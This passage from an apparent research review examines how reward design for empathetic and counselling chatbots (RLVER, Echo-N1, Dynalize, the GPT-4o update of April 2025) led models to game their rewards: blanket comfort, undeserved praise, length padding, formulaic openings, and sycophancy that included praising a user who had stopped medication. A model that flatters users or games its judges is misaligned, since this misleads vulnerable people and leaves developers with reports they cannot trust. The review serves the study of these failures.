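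A model's behaviour before training poorly predicted what it would learn. Three models from one family all started with no gap, but the smallest of them, with 4 billion parameters, ended up worse than two even smaller models. Most standard safety tests were no better at predicting the outcome. The exception, a sycophancy test, predicted harm well in the advice setting but not in therapy.

Eshuijs and colleagues also checked which harmless features of replies correlated with high ratings. In therapy and advice conversations, replies that asked the user a question scored higher, while refusals, cautions and suggestions to consult a professional scored lower. They did not report whether questions became more common during training. But the ratings rewarded the model for asking more questions and referring fewer people to professionals, even in conversations where it encouraged nothing harmful.

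## Models rewarded for making a simulated user feel better

A simulated user can report a mood instead of a rating. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent used this mood as the reward for training a small chatbot. They wanted to make the model more empathetic, so more comforting language was part of the aim. Offering comfort becomes an unintended strategy if the model also comforts people who need something else.

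### How a mood becomes a score

The simulated user comes from an earlier evaluation system called SAGE and runs on the language model DeepSeek-V3. It has a persona (including age, job, hobbies and way of speaking), a background story, the goal of having a heart-to-heart talk, and one of eight hidden intentions, such as wanting sincere praise or advice that really helps. The simulated user may hint at this intention but must not reveal it.

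After each reply from the chatbot, DeepSeek-V3 writes an analysis of what the chatbot meant, whether this fits the hidden intention, and how the character feels about it. The analysis ends with a number from −10 to +10, which changes a running emotion score between 0 and 100. DeepSeek-V3 then uses the analysis to write the user's next message. The conversation ends when the score reaches 100 and the user says a grateful goodbye, when the score falls so low that the user leaves, or when it reaches a limit, which the paper gives as both eight and ten turns. The reward for the conversation is

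reward = final emotion score / 100

If the score is 50 and the last four replies change it by +8, +6, −3 and +9, it ends at 70 and the reward is 0.7. Unlike a reward for longer conversations, this one gives the chatbot no reason to keep a contented user talking, but it also gives no direct credit for solving the user's problem.

### Scores with and without written reasoning

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. They used the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO, which limits how far each update can change the model, and GRPO, which compares each of several attempts with their average. With each algorithm, they trained one version that wrote out its reasoning before every reply and one that did not.

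The first two columns of results below are average final emotion scores. The others are percentages on standard tests.

| Model | Emotional support | Everyday chat | Mathematics | Coding | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.3 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO, no reasoning | 61.7 | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO, reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, no reasoning | 68.3 | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
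| GRPO, reasoning | 72.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

The best version came close to Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4 on emotional support. The share of the model's support conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. The result therefore shows that the model became very good at raising this simulator's score, but is weaker evidence that it became good at supporting people.

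Written reasoning raised the emotion scores with both algorithms. Models trained without it tended to settle on safe phrases such as "You're not alone". That phrase is also on the list of supportive phrases that the MIT researchers drew up after rewarding bots for users' laughter. An LLM judge gave the PPO version with reasoning the highest marks for depth of empathy and insight into what the user needed, and the PPO version without reasoning the highest mark for practical solutions.

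### Comfort for users who wanted a solution

Half of the 500 simulated users in training had a hidden intention that comfort alone should not satisfy. They wanted advice, a critical analysis of what had gone wrong, help reflecting on it, or an explanation of other people's behaviour. The other half wanted empathy, a listener, praise, or agreement that they were not at fault. A model that could tell what each user wanted should have learned to give both kinds of reply.

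Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in the model's replies at intervals during training. Praise and deep empathy became much more common, while advice and problem analysis stayed rare. Deep empathy rose more than eightfold in the PPO version with reasoning. On a scale from −5 (solutions) to +5 (empathy), every version started on the solution side and moved sharply towards empathy, with the two reasoning versions reaching about +4.

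The researchers interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and they describe advice as a low-effort shortcut that the reward stopped the model from exploiting. But the model may have learned to comfort nearly everyone because comfort nearly always raised the score. This is plausible because the instructions tell the simulated user to satisfy its "emotional value" through talking, and tell the chatbot to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. The researchers also acknowledge that their standard simulated user may respond well to general encouragement that does not address its hidden intention.

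The PPO version with reasoning, however, may have learned when advice was welcome. Its advice lowered the emotion score by about 4 points on average at the start of training but raised it by the end. Separate results for the users who wanted advice would help settle this, but the published scores are averages over all eight intentions.

In one published example, the simulated user has presented an idea at work and been told by the boss that it lacks depth. The user secretly wants praise, but asks, "What should I do now to turn things around?" In its reasoning, the PPO model notes that the user wants concrete next steps. Its reply briefly mentions talking to the boss, presenting the idea again or rethinking the approach, and surrounds these options with reassurance that the user is already taking control. It later describes the user's behaviour at the meeting as leadership, but never asks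 what the idea was. The version without reasoning offers more practical help, but it also calls the idea "really sharp stuff" without having seen it.

The reward favored reassurance here because the simulated user secretly wanted praise. But a real person who asks what to do next may just want an answer. Training with simulated users who hide their intentions can teach a model to treat a practical question as a request for comfort.

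The reward also directly encourages sycophancy. In 66 of the training scenarios, the user wanted to hear that they were not at fault, and the reward did not depend on whether this was true. As evidence against reward hacking, Wang and colleagues show that higher scores did not simply come from longer replies. This check would not detect undeserved praise or agreement, which can be brief.

### A simulated user who is harder to please

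To stop the simulated user from rewarding general encouragement, the researchers tried a stricter version that revealed less about itself and responded well only when a reply addressed its hidden intention. On the same set of replies, the stricter user's mood improved after 33.1%, compared with 52.4% for the standard user.

Models trained with the stricter user did worse, even when they were tested with that user. With reasoning, they scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for models trained with the standard user. Without reasoning, the scores were 25.9 and 47.7. The version with reasoning also became worse at offering solutions, probably because most of its training conversations never reached a point where the user would accept advice, so it had few successes to learn from. Bao and colleagues got similarly disappointing results when they trained customer-service agents with less forthcoming customers.

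### Conversations that are not emotional

The tests outside emotional support do not show whether the comforting style spread. The everyday chat test still measured the simulated user's mood, so a needlessly soothing reply about the weather could have scored well. The mathematics and coding tests check only whether the answer is correct, so a correct solution gets the same mark even if it begins by praising the user's perseverance.

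These tests show that the model largely kept its other skills. Testing saved copies of the model on ordinary requests, such as correcting a spreadsheet formula, would show whether its manner had changed too. Researchers would need to leave out the instruction to cheer up a friend, because that instruction alone could produce the reassurance.

### A reward model that preferred long replies

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) at the company NatureSelect trained a 32-billion-parameter companion model on a different kind of empathy reward. The model wrote single replies to existing conversation histories, without a live simulated user, which let the researchers compare different ways of scoring a reply.

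One scorer was a *scalar* reward model, which gives each reply a single number. The group made it by training WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter model, on pairs of better and worse replies. The other was a *generative* judge, a language model that writes an analysis of the user and of two replies before choosing between them. The scalar model was more accurate than the judge both on new pairs (98% against 93.3%) and on pairs from an unfamiliar source (78.3% against 69%).

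The scalar model nevertheless failed as a reward. Within a few training steps, the policy's replies grew to the maximum length regardless of their content. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the preference data, in which the better replies were usually longer. With the generative judge, the reward rose steadily and the replies did not grow in this way. That run also rewarded replies for sounding human, which may have helped keep them short.

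When general-purpose language models judged whether a reply sounded human, the second reward kept rising while the replies became stranger. One reply calls the reader "the hero in my heart" and ends by repeating the word "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro classified it as human with 95% confidence, on the grounds that strong emotion can make a person's language break down.

The group then trained its own judges of human-sounding language. A judge that saw only the reply was slightly more accurate than one that also saw the conversation, and far better at recognising the strange replies collected earlier. But using it as the reward led the policy to write natural-sounding replies with poor logic. As with the empathy scorers, accuracy on a fixed set of examples poorly predicted which judge the policy would exploit.

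Echo-N1 developed a different style from the Tencent model. It succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while the model it started from always failed. It was better at helping users rethink their problems than at emotional acceptance, even though the empathy judge's instructions warn against overly rational replies. The sample is small, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored these conversations and also supplied the replies used for comparison in training. Even so, the result suggests that a reward intended to measure empathy does not always lead to more comforting talk.

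### Why a coarser reward can be harder to exploit

The generative judge compared each reply with a fixed reference answer and gave the policy a reward of 1 if the reply was better and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues tested both features of this reward, the comparison and the yes-or-no result, on the scalar model. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 training samples when the reward was the model's raw score, and after about 4,000 when it was the estimated probability of beating a reference answer. Converting this probability into a yes-or-no reward also delayed hacking.

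Suppose a reply has an estimated 60% chance of beating the reference, and each sentence of padding adds two percentage points because the scorer rates longer replies higher. Ten such sentences raise the estimate to 80%. If the reward is the estimated probability, it rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so training reinforces the padding. If the reward is 1 for any estimate above 50%, both versions get 1, so the padding adds no reward.

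The yes-or-no reward removes the incentive to keep padding replies that already win, but it strengthens the incentive to pad those just below the threshold. Three sentences of padding are enough to raise a reply's chance of beating the reference from 45% to 51%, which raises its reward from 0 to 1. This may be why the yes-or-no reward delayed the problem without ending it. It also gives a reply that is barely better than the reference the same reward as an excellent one.

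The reference answer helps in a related way, because it makes the score a probability, which cannot exceed 1, whereas a raw score may keep rising as replies get longer. Zhang and colleagues add that a yes-or-no comparison is closer to how people judge replies, because people can often say which of two replies they prefer but not by how much.

### Needless affirmation without an emotional reward

An LLM judge can encourage similar habits even when nobody is trying to reward comfort. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The judge, which was the same model before training, scored each prediction on how closely its meaning matched what the person had actually said and whether it included all the relevant information.

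The policy learned to write very long replies, reaffirm details unnecessarily and ask needless questions. It also repeated earlier messages and listed alternative replies in parentheses. Many of these habits probably raised the completeness score, because a reply full of guesses is more likely to contain what the person said. The researchers filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a reward based on length, but this introduced other exploits.

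The judge's scores rose throughout training, while the model assigned lower probability to what people had actually said. Two human annotators compared the models' replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The original model had a win rate of 36.5%, and the models trained on the judge's scores won no comparisons.

Written reasoning made this worse. The version with reasoning received a judge's score of about 1.8 out of 2, compared with 1.4 without it, but assigned a far lower probability to the real replies. This complicates the finding that reasoning improved RLVER. Reasoning may have helped that model understand users, or it may have helped it work out what the simulator would reward, and the simulator's own score does not show which.

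Gandhi and colleagues got much better results when they rewarded reasoning only for making the person's real reply more probable. That model had a win rate of 49.75%, so annotators liked its replies about as much as the real ones. This reward is harder to satisfy with empty affirmation because it depends on words that a person wrote. But it teaches a model to talk like people, who do not always comfort each other well.

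### Whether an emotion score is verifiable

Wang and colleagues call their reward "verifiable", a term usually used for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. They use it because each change in the emotion score follows from a written analysis of the persona, the conversation and the user's goals. This is an advantage over a scalar reward model because a researcher can read why the score rose. With the same inputs and fixed settings, the calculation should also be reproducible.

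But repeating the calculation only confirms that DeepSeek-V3 assigns this score to this character, not that a real person would feel better after the same conversation. Rewards built from clinicians' preferences at least start from human judgements, while this reward is based on the mood of a character that a language model invented.

The researchers cite earlier evidence that the score correlates strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy in individual replies. This correlation would support using the score to compare existing models, but it might not hold once a model is trained on the score. In the preference data for Echo-N1, longer replies were better on average, but a policy then learned to write long replies that weren't good.

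Zhang and colleagues object that SAGE uses the same language model to play the user and to score the chatbot, which they see as a risk of collusion. For example, the simulated user might drop a hint that a similar model would easily recognise, then reward the chatbot for recognising it. In their own evaluation, they withhold the scoring criteria from the model playing the user and use a separate model to score the conversation. This reduces the risk, but the scorer is still a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also came first in the ranking.

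A stronger test would randomly assign real people to the original or the trained model, then ask how they felt right afterwards and again some days later. The later question matters because the reward doesn't account for anything that happens after the conversation ends. Someone who is told that an argument wasn't their fault, when it was, may feel better that evening but put off apologizing.

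## A counselling model trained on psychologists' preferences

In a study published in October 2026, Baldo and colleagues used psychologists' preferences as the reward for a counselling chatbot. The chatbot developed habits that made it worse at counselling, even though clinical psychologists should be harder to please with empty comfort than a language model playing an unhappy friend. The group tried to correct these habits during training with a method called Dynalize. Most of the group work at Sword Health, which sells digital health care, including its own mental-health model.

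The policy was a 35-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, which the company had already fine-tuned to give clinically appropriate replies. The reinforcement learning used 10,000 samples from real conversations, which the company anonymised and has not released. Each sample contained a conversation up to a patient's message, and the policy wrote the counsellor's reply.

In each of the 200 training steps, the policy generated 16 replies to each of 32 conversations, and a Bradley-Terry reward model scored the replies. The reward model had been trained on about 30,000 examples based on psychologists' annotations, and it picked the preferred reply in about 78% of test cases.

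Baldo and colleagues tested saved copies of the policy on an outside benchmark, *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025). In this benchmark, one language model plays a patient with a detailed life history, the chatbot plays the counsellor, and an LLM judge scores the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The tests used 50 patient profiles, with ten turns per conversation.

### The reward rose while the benchmark fell

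With the reward model alone, the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell, averaging 3.39 over the last quarter of training (the "end" value in the table). The reward model's score rose throughout. The table also includes the run with Dynalize's penalties.

| MindEval criterion | Reward model only, best copy | Reward model only, end | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
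| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| AI-specific communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Average | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

About half of the decline came from the last criterion, which penalises repeated phrases, excessive hedging, shallow validation and replies that seem to follow a template. Scores on the other four criteria fell by 0.19 points on average. The model therefore became more mechanical and, according to the judge, a somewhat worse counsellor.

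### How "Okay" spread

To see what had changed, the researchers ran saved copies of the policy on the same 1,000 conversations from outside the training data. The share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%.

They also checked the final replies against 20 undesirable patterns that Dynalize had identified in its own run. More than 90% of the replies showed at least one. Common patterns included asking several questions at once, offering patients a choice of options, restating their words at length, and telling them what they had just realised about themselves.

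The average reply matched more than four of the 20 patterns, nearly three times as many as at the start of training. The patterns overlap, so this count overstates the number of separate faults. For example, five of them describe unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or an exercise works, and one short explanation can match several.

In one published example, the counsellor asks whether the patient managed to pause when irritation built up or whether it took over. The patient answers, "Kinda took over". The model trained on the reward alone opens with "Okay" and recounts the patient's week. It then asks what small thing they could try at a family brunch that morning, suggests three possibilities, and asks again what would feel workable.

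A psychologist comparing two replies from a counsellor might reasonably prefer the one that begins with "Okay", because it sounds relaxed and acknowledges what the patient said. But if about six in ten of the counsellor's replies begin this way, whether the patient has described a pleasant afternoon or a lost friendship, the word no longer shows that the counsellor was listening.

The reward model could not detect this repetition in ordinary training because it scored one reply at a time, and the counsellor's earlier messages came from the recorded conversation, not from the policy. Each "Okay" could therefore earn a slightly higher score, with no penalty for repetition.

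A chatbot can cause trouble the first time it asks several questions at once or offers a list of options. A psychologist in the study by Pombal and colleagues objected when a chatbot gave four options to a patient with severe depression and low energy, because so many choices can make it hard to act. That chatbot was a general-purpose model, so a chatbot can also do this without being trained on Sword Health's reward.

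### Writing penalties during training

Dynalize keeps the reward model and adds a list of penalties that changes as the policy changes:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model called GLM 5.2, the *proposer*, reads 32 recent replies. It sees their scores, whether each was above or below the average for its conversation, and the penalties already in force.
2. The proposer looks for bad habits in the high-scoring replies and describes them as possible penalties. A proposal needs evidence from at least two conversations, and another check discards it if an existing penalty already covers the same behaviour. At most one new penalty is added each time.
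3. A smaller model, the judge, checks every reply in training against the current list.
4. If none of the replies in a training step triggers a penalty, the system removes that penalty. The proposer can bring it back if the habit returns.

The proposer works in the background, so training does not have to wait for it. The reward for a reply is

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

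As an invented example, suppose the policy writes two replies to the same message. One opens with "Okay", asks two questions and gets 1.6 from the reward model. The other asks a single plain question and gets 1.0. Without penalties, training would favour the first reply. With a half-point penalty for each of its two habits, its reward falls to 0.6 and training favours the plain reply. If only the penalty for "Okay" applies, the first reply still gets 1.1, and training favours it. A habit that adds more than half a point to the score can therefore increase the reward despite its penalty.

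The timing of the penalty also matters, because the update compares each reply only with other replies to the same message. If all 16 replies open with "Okay", the penalty takes 0.5 from each and leaves the differences unchanged. The policy can learn nothing from the penalty until at least one reply begins differently. Checking for new habits every few steps makes it more likely that some replies still lack the habit when the penalty is introduced.

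### What the penalties achieved

The run with penalties averaged 3.84 on MindEval over the last quarter, 0.45 points above the run without them. The reward model scored its replies slightly lower, at 0.92 against 1.00. GLM 5.2 had listed the faults and was also the MindEval judge, so it might have given higher scores to replies that avoided those faults. The group therefore had two other models judge the same conversations, and the penalised run led by 0.46 points with one and 0.64 with the other.

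"Okay" became more common at the same rate as in the other run until step 47, when a penalty for conversational filler, with "Okay, so" as an example, took effect. Saying "Okay", stacking questions and telling patients what they had realised all continued at low rates until the end of training. Several rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, and their penalties lapsed.

The published examples contain signs that the penalised model substituted one kind of filler for another. When the patient says that irritation "kinda took over", its reply is much shorter but opens with "Got it", which is hard to distinguish from the filler it replaced. It also still asks a two-part question: what this looked like, then what the patient did, said or felt. But it asks about what happened, while the other model had already moved on to planning for brunch.

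If the group had stopped the ordinary run at its best point, it would have kept a model scoring 3.69 and gained 0.30 of the penalised run's 0.45-point advantage without using penalties. But stopping early requires an outside test good enough to identify the best point, and it gives up anything the model could have learned from further training. The penalised run went on to reach a best score of 3.92.

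The ordinary run may also have been less constrained than is usual with a preference reward. Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, the documentation for the training software the group used, describes a KL term that compares the current policy with the recent version that wrote the replies, whereas the usual KL penalty compares it with the original model. The term limits each update, but small changes can still add up over 200 steps. It isn't certain that the run used this term, because the paper describes a slightly different update rule from the one in the current documentation. The paper reports no comparison with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Such a penalty might have slowed the spread of "Okay", but perhaps also prevented some useful learning.

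### Training on whole conversations

If the policy has to continue its own conversations, the reward model's input includes the policy's earlier replies, so it might give a lower score to a fourth consecutive reply that begins with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues tested this with multi-turn reinforcement learning. A language model simulated the patient, and the policy wrote up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply based on the conversation so far, and the reward was the average of these scores.

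The result was much the same. Without penalties, MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. With Dynalize, MindEval scores stayed high, and the proposer again found stacked questions and questions framed as options. It also found inflated praise for patients' insights, which is close to flattery, and a routine closing question asking if there was anything else to discuss.

With multi-turn training, the reward model could learn to penalise repetition, but nothing ensured that it did. If the psychologists rarely compared replies in conversations where the counsellor kept repeating the same opening, the model would have learned little about the problem from their preferences. The paper does not report how often replies began with "Okay" in this run, and the reward model may have discouraged that word but not other habits.

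The multi-turn penalties were also flawed because they did not increase with repetition. A conversation lost 0.5 points for each type of penalty it triggered, no matter how many replies triggered it. Four uses of a stock phrase lowered the score by the same amount as one, so after the first use the penalty gave the policy no further incentive to avoid the phrase, even though the original complaint was about repetition.

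### Retraining the reward model

The researchers also used the list of habits to try to repair the reward model. They made about 15,000 new pairs from replies written during training. Both replies in a pair answered the same message. The preferred reply triggered no penalty and had a reward-model score in the top quarter, while the other triggered at least one penalty. The researchers added these pairs to the original 30,000 examples and trained a new reward model.

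The new reward model did not solve the problem. MindEval scores again rose and then fell as the reward increased, and Dynalize again did better than the reward model alone. With the new model, the proposer found 15 habits, which Baldo and colleagues call mostly different from the first list. "Okay" and similar openings are absent, but two of the 15 habits involve asking several questions at once, and another involves putting answer options inside a question, although the new pairs were meant to correct these habits.

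One new entry was for replies that were too short, such as "Night." at the end of a conversation. Many of the original penalties were for padding, so the new pairs may have led the reward model to score short replies too highly.

As far as the paper describes, the two runs differed only in the reward model, so the change in habits suggests that the reward caused at least some of them. But the lists of habits come from a proposer that reads small samples, so a habit missing from a list may still have been present. Counting "Okay" in replies from the models trained with each reward model would have been a better test.

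A smaller experiment shows more directly how correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty for length. Its replies became shorter, but it expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. The same training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

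Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies cannot show whether the correction worked, because the problem appears only in the replies a policy writes after training on the corrected reward. For example, Sword Health's two reward models had almost identical accuracy on test examples (78.5% and 78.6%), which gave no indication of what the policy would learn from each.

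Dynalize has an advantage here because it keeps analysing new replies. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of their booking assistant's training, the assistant switched from giving false confirmations to discouraging users. A proposer might have detected the new tactic and penalised it. But Dynalize's penalties can also push a policy towards a fault that nobody is looking for.

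Two of the 20 counselling penalties discourage hedging, including phrases such as "tell me if this misses the mark". A counsellor who stops checking whether an interpretation is right may sound clearer but also impose a wrong interpretation on the patient. MindEval also counts excessive hedging as a fault, so it might reward this change instead of exposing it.

### Habits in the reasoning text

The policy writes out its reasoning before its reply. The reward model scores only the reply, but habits spread to the reasoning too. The clearest evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Baldo and colleagues trained the same Qwen model, without the counselling fine-tuning, to write short stories. They used a published model of readers' preferences as the reward.

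Without penalties, nearly all the stories eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of reasoning texts that named the source of the prompts, a Reddit forum for story ideas, rose from 1% to 59%. Nobody scored the reasoning, but the policy writes it first and bases the story on it. Training can therefore reinforce whatever reasoning usually comes before a high-scoring story, including parts that contribute nothing.

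Naming a forum is harmless, but developers may learn less about what a model is trying to do when its reasoning is formulaic. The paper gives no comparable figure for counselling.

The stories also provide some support from outside the company, because the prompts, the reward model and the benchmark came from other researchers. The benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 56.0 out of 100 with the reward model alone, but was 60.8 when penalties were added.

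### Limits of the evidence

Other researchers cannot repeat the counselling experiment because the conversations and the reward model are private. Without the psychologists' comparisons, they also cannot tell whether the psychologists liked "Okay" and stacked questions or the reward model overgeneralised from other features of the replies the psychologists preferred.

Sword Health has a commercial interest in the subject. Its page *Beyond Prompting* (2026), aimed at health plans and managers of employee benefits, promotes the company's mental-health model and the MindEval benchmark, which three of the Dynalize researchers also worked on. However, the study does report that the company's own reward model made its chatbot worse.

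MindEval is also only a rough measure of counselling quality. Pombal and colleagues found that their LLM judge agreed about 67% of the time with the average of four psychologists on which of two chatbots had done better with the same patient. Guessing would give 50%. Individual psychologists agreed with one another at similar rates, between 53% and 76% of the time. But the study used a different judge model from the ones used for Dynalize, and it compared three general-purpose chatbots, not successive copies of one counselling model.

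According to the psychologists, the simulated patients shared information readily and accepted suggestions too easily. Patients this compliant will not complain about being asked three questions at once. The benchmark also excludes crises such as imminent self-harm, and the score does not measure whether real patients would recover.

The penalties improved scores most on the criterion that overlaps most with them, since both target formulaic language. The group also used a version of the judge's instructions that takes reply length into account, and many penalties discourage long replies. The gains on the other four criteria, 0.29 points on average, are therefore better evidence that the counselling improved.

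The penalty list depends on what the proposer recognises as a fault. The proposer's instructions give inflated length, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical examples, so it did not discover these categories on its own. The paper does not report that psychologists reviewed the list, although some penalties, such as those for hedging, could conflict with what the psychologists wanted.

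The proposer also acts only after a habit has appeared, and it can miss rare ones. Suppose a harmful habit appears only with one patient in 50, the share of susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Each check samples replies to 16 conversations, and a new penalty needs evidence from at least two of them. Only about 4% of checks would include at least two such patients. The chance of at least one such check in 40 is about 80%, but the proposer would still have to recognise the pattern from very few replies.

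## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale with ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model at the time, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. The company withdrew the update and published two statements explaining what had gone wrong. No other company has explained so fully how a reward may have changed a chatbot's manner, but OpenAI's explanation is an admission rather than the result of a published experiment.

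### Rollout and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the older version first and that paying users were due to follow on 29 April.

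OpenAI acknowledged that, as well as complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It might, for example, tell an angry user that the anger was justified, which is sycophantic even without praise.

Users posted many examples. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes someone who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. In a more serious case, included in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user reported having stopped their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. People chose these examples because they were striking, and some were deliberately baiting the chatbot, so the examples show how far the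 model would go without establishing how common such responses were.

### How a new reward can change which reply wins

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer statement, published on 2 May, it said that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data, and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. One of the changes was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

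OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift. OpenAI does not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight each reward had.

An invented example shows how this could work. A user asks whether to spend their savings on the cereal café. The primary reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the thumbs reward's share of the total weight, the combined rewards are

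candid reply: (1 − w) × 0.8 + w × 0.5

flattering reply: (1 − w) × 0.6 + w × 0.9

The last column below uses the formula for training with a KL penalty, where b is 0.2, and assumes that the original model wrote the two replies equally often.

| Weight of thumbs reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 48% |
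| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 55% |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once the thumbs reward has more than a third of the weight. The candid reply still earns more of the primary reward, by the same margin, but that margin now counts for less. Even at a weight of 0.3, where the candid reply still scores higher overall, flattering replies are almost twice as common as they were without the thumbs reward.

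OpenAI also suspects that changes which had looked beneficial individually tipped the balance when combined. Suppose the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.3, which leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.02. A separate change, perhaps to the training data, narrows the primary reward's preference for candour from 0.20 to 0.15. On its own, that change leaves the candid reply comfortably ahead. With both changes, the difference is

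0.7 × 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.015

and the flattering reply wins. OpenAI's usual practice was to test many small adjustments independently and then combine them, so it could have approved both changes without seeing this result until it evaluated the combined model.

### How strong the evidence for this cause is

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It published no *ablation*, a set of comparison runs that each leave out one change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update would have been sycophantic without the thumbs reward. OpenAI was even less sure about the role of memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

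Other accounts attribute the problem more firmly to user feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose *New York Times* investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI teams examined the update and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they do not describe how the teams established this. Franzen (2025), in *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*, cites Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, who said the company had not built in enough nuance when it used this feedback. But Franzen notes that OpenAI never blamed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone.

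According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the last couple of updates had been too flattering. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it cannot explain the March version's sycophancy. In February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of comparisons in which users chose between two answers. Training on those choices could have taught the model to flatter in the way Shapira and colleagues describe, even without the thumbs reward.

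It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. In its first statement, OpenAI says it normally uses thumbs feedback to teach its models, while in the second it describes an additional reward introduced in the April update. These can both be true if earlier versions used the data differently, for example to choose training examples, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The emergency change on Sunday night fits this account, but it would also have made sense if training were the only cause. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that a prompt can't just turn off sycophancy once training has built it into the model.

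OpenAI compared the two versions and reported that the April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, so that effect is well established. The reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings likely contributed, since OpenAI knows how it trained the model and had little to gain from blaming itself, but how much it contributed is unknown.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before launch, OpenAI tested the update offline, on fixed sets of messages, for personality and for skills such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

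OpenAI then ran A/B tests of several candidates with a small share of users. The April update, known internally as HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

The A/B test results were much weaker evidence of quality than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and one of its main tests counted the same kind of ratings. If the model had learned to earn approval by flattering users, the flattery would also have raised its score on that test.

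Return visits are a more separate measure, because OpenAI does not report using them as a reward, but flattery can bring people back too.

The A/B results also seem to conflict with the complaints that followed, possibly because each person in the test saw only their own conversations, where a compliment may have seemed deserved. After the release, users compared screenshots and could see that ChatGPT was flattering nearly everyone. The people who complained on social media may also have been a vocal minority. In that case, the test correctly measured what most users liked, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat this as a measure of whether the model was good for them.

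The only check that raised a warning relied on people's judgement. Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". According to OpenAI, some of them felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a clearer warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and three employees said the team opened a channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though perhaps that discussion never became part of the formal review.

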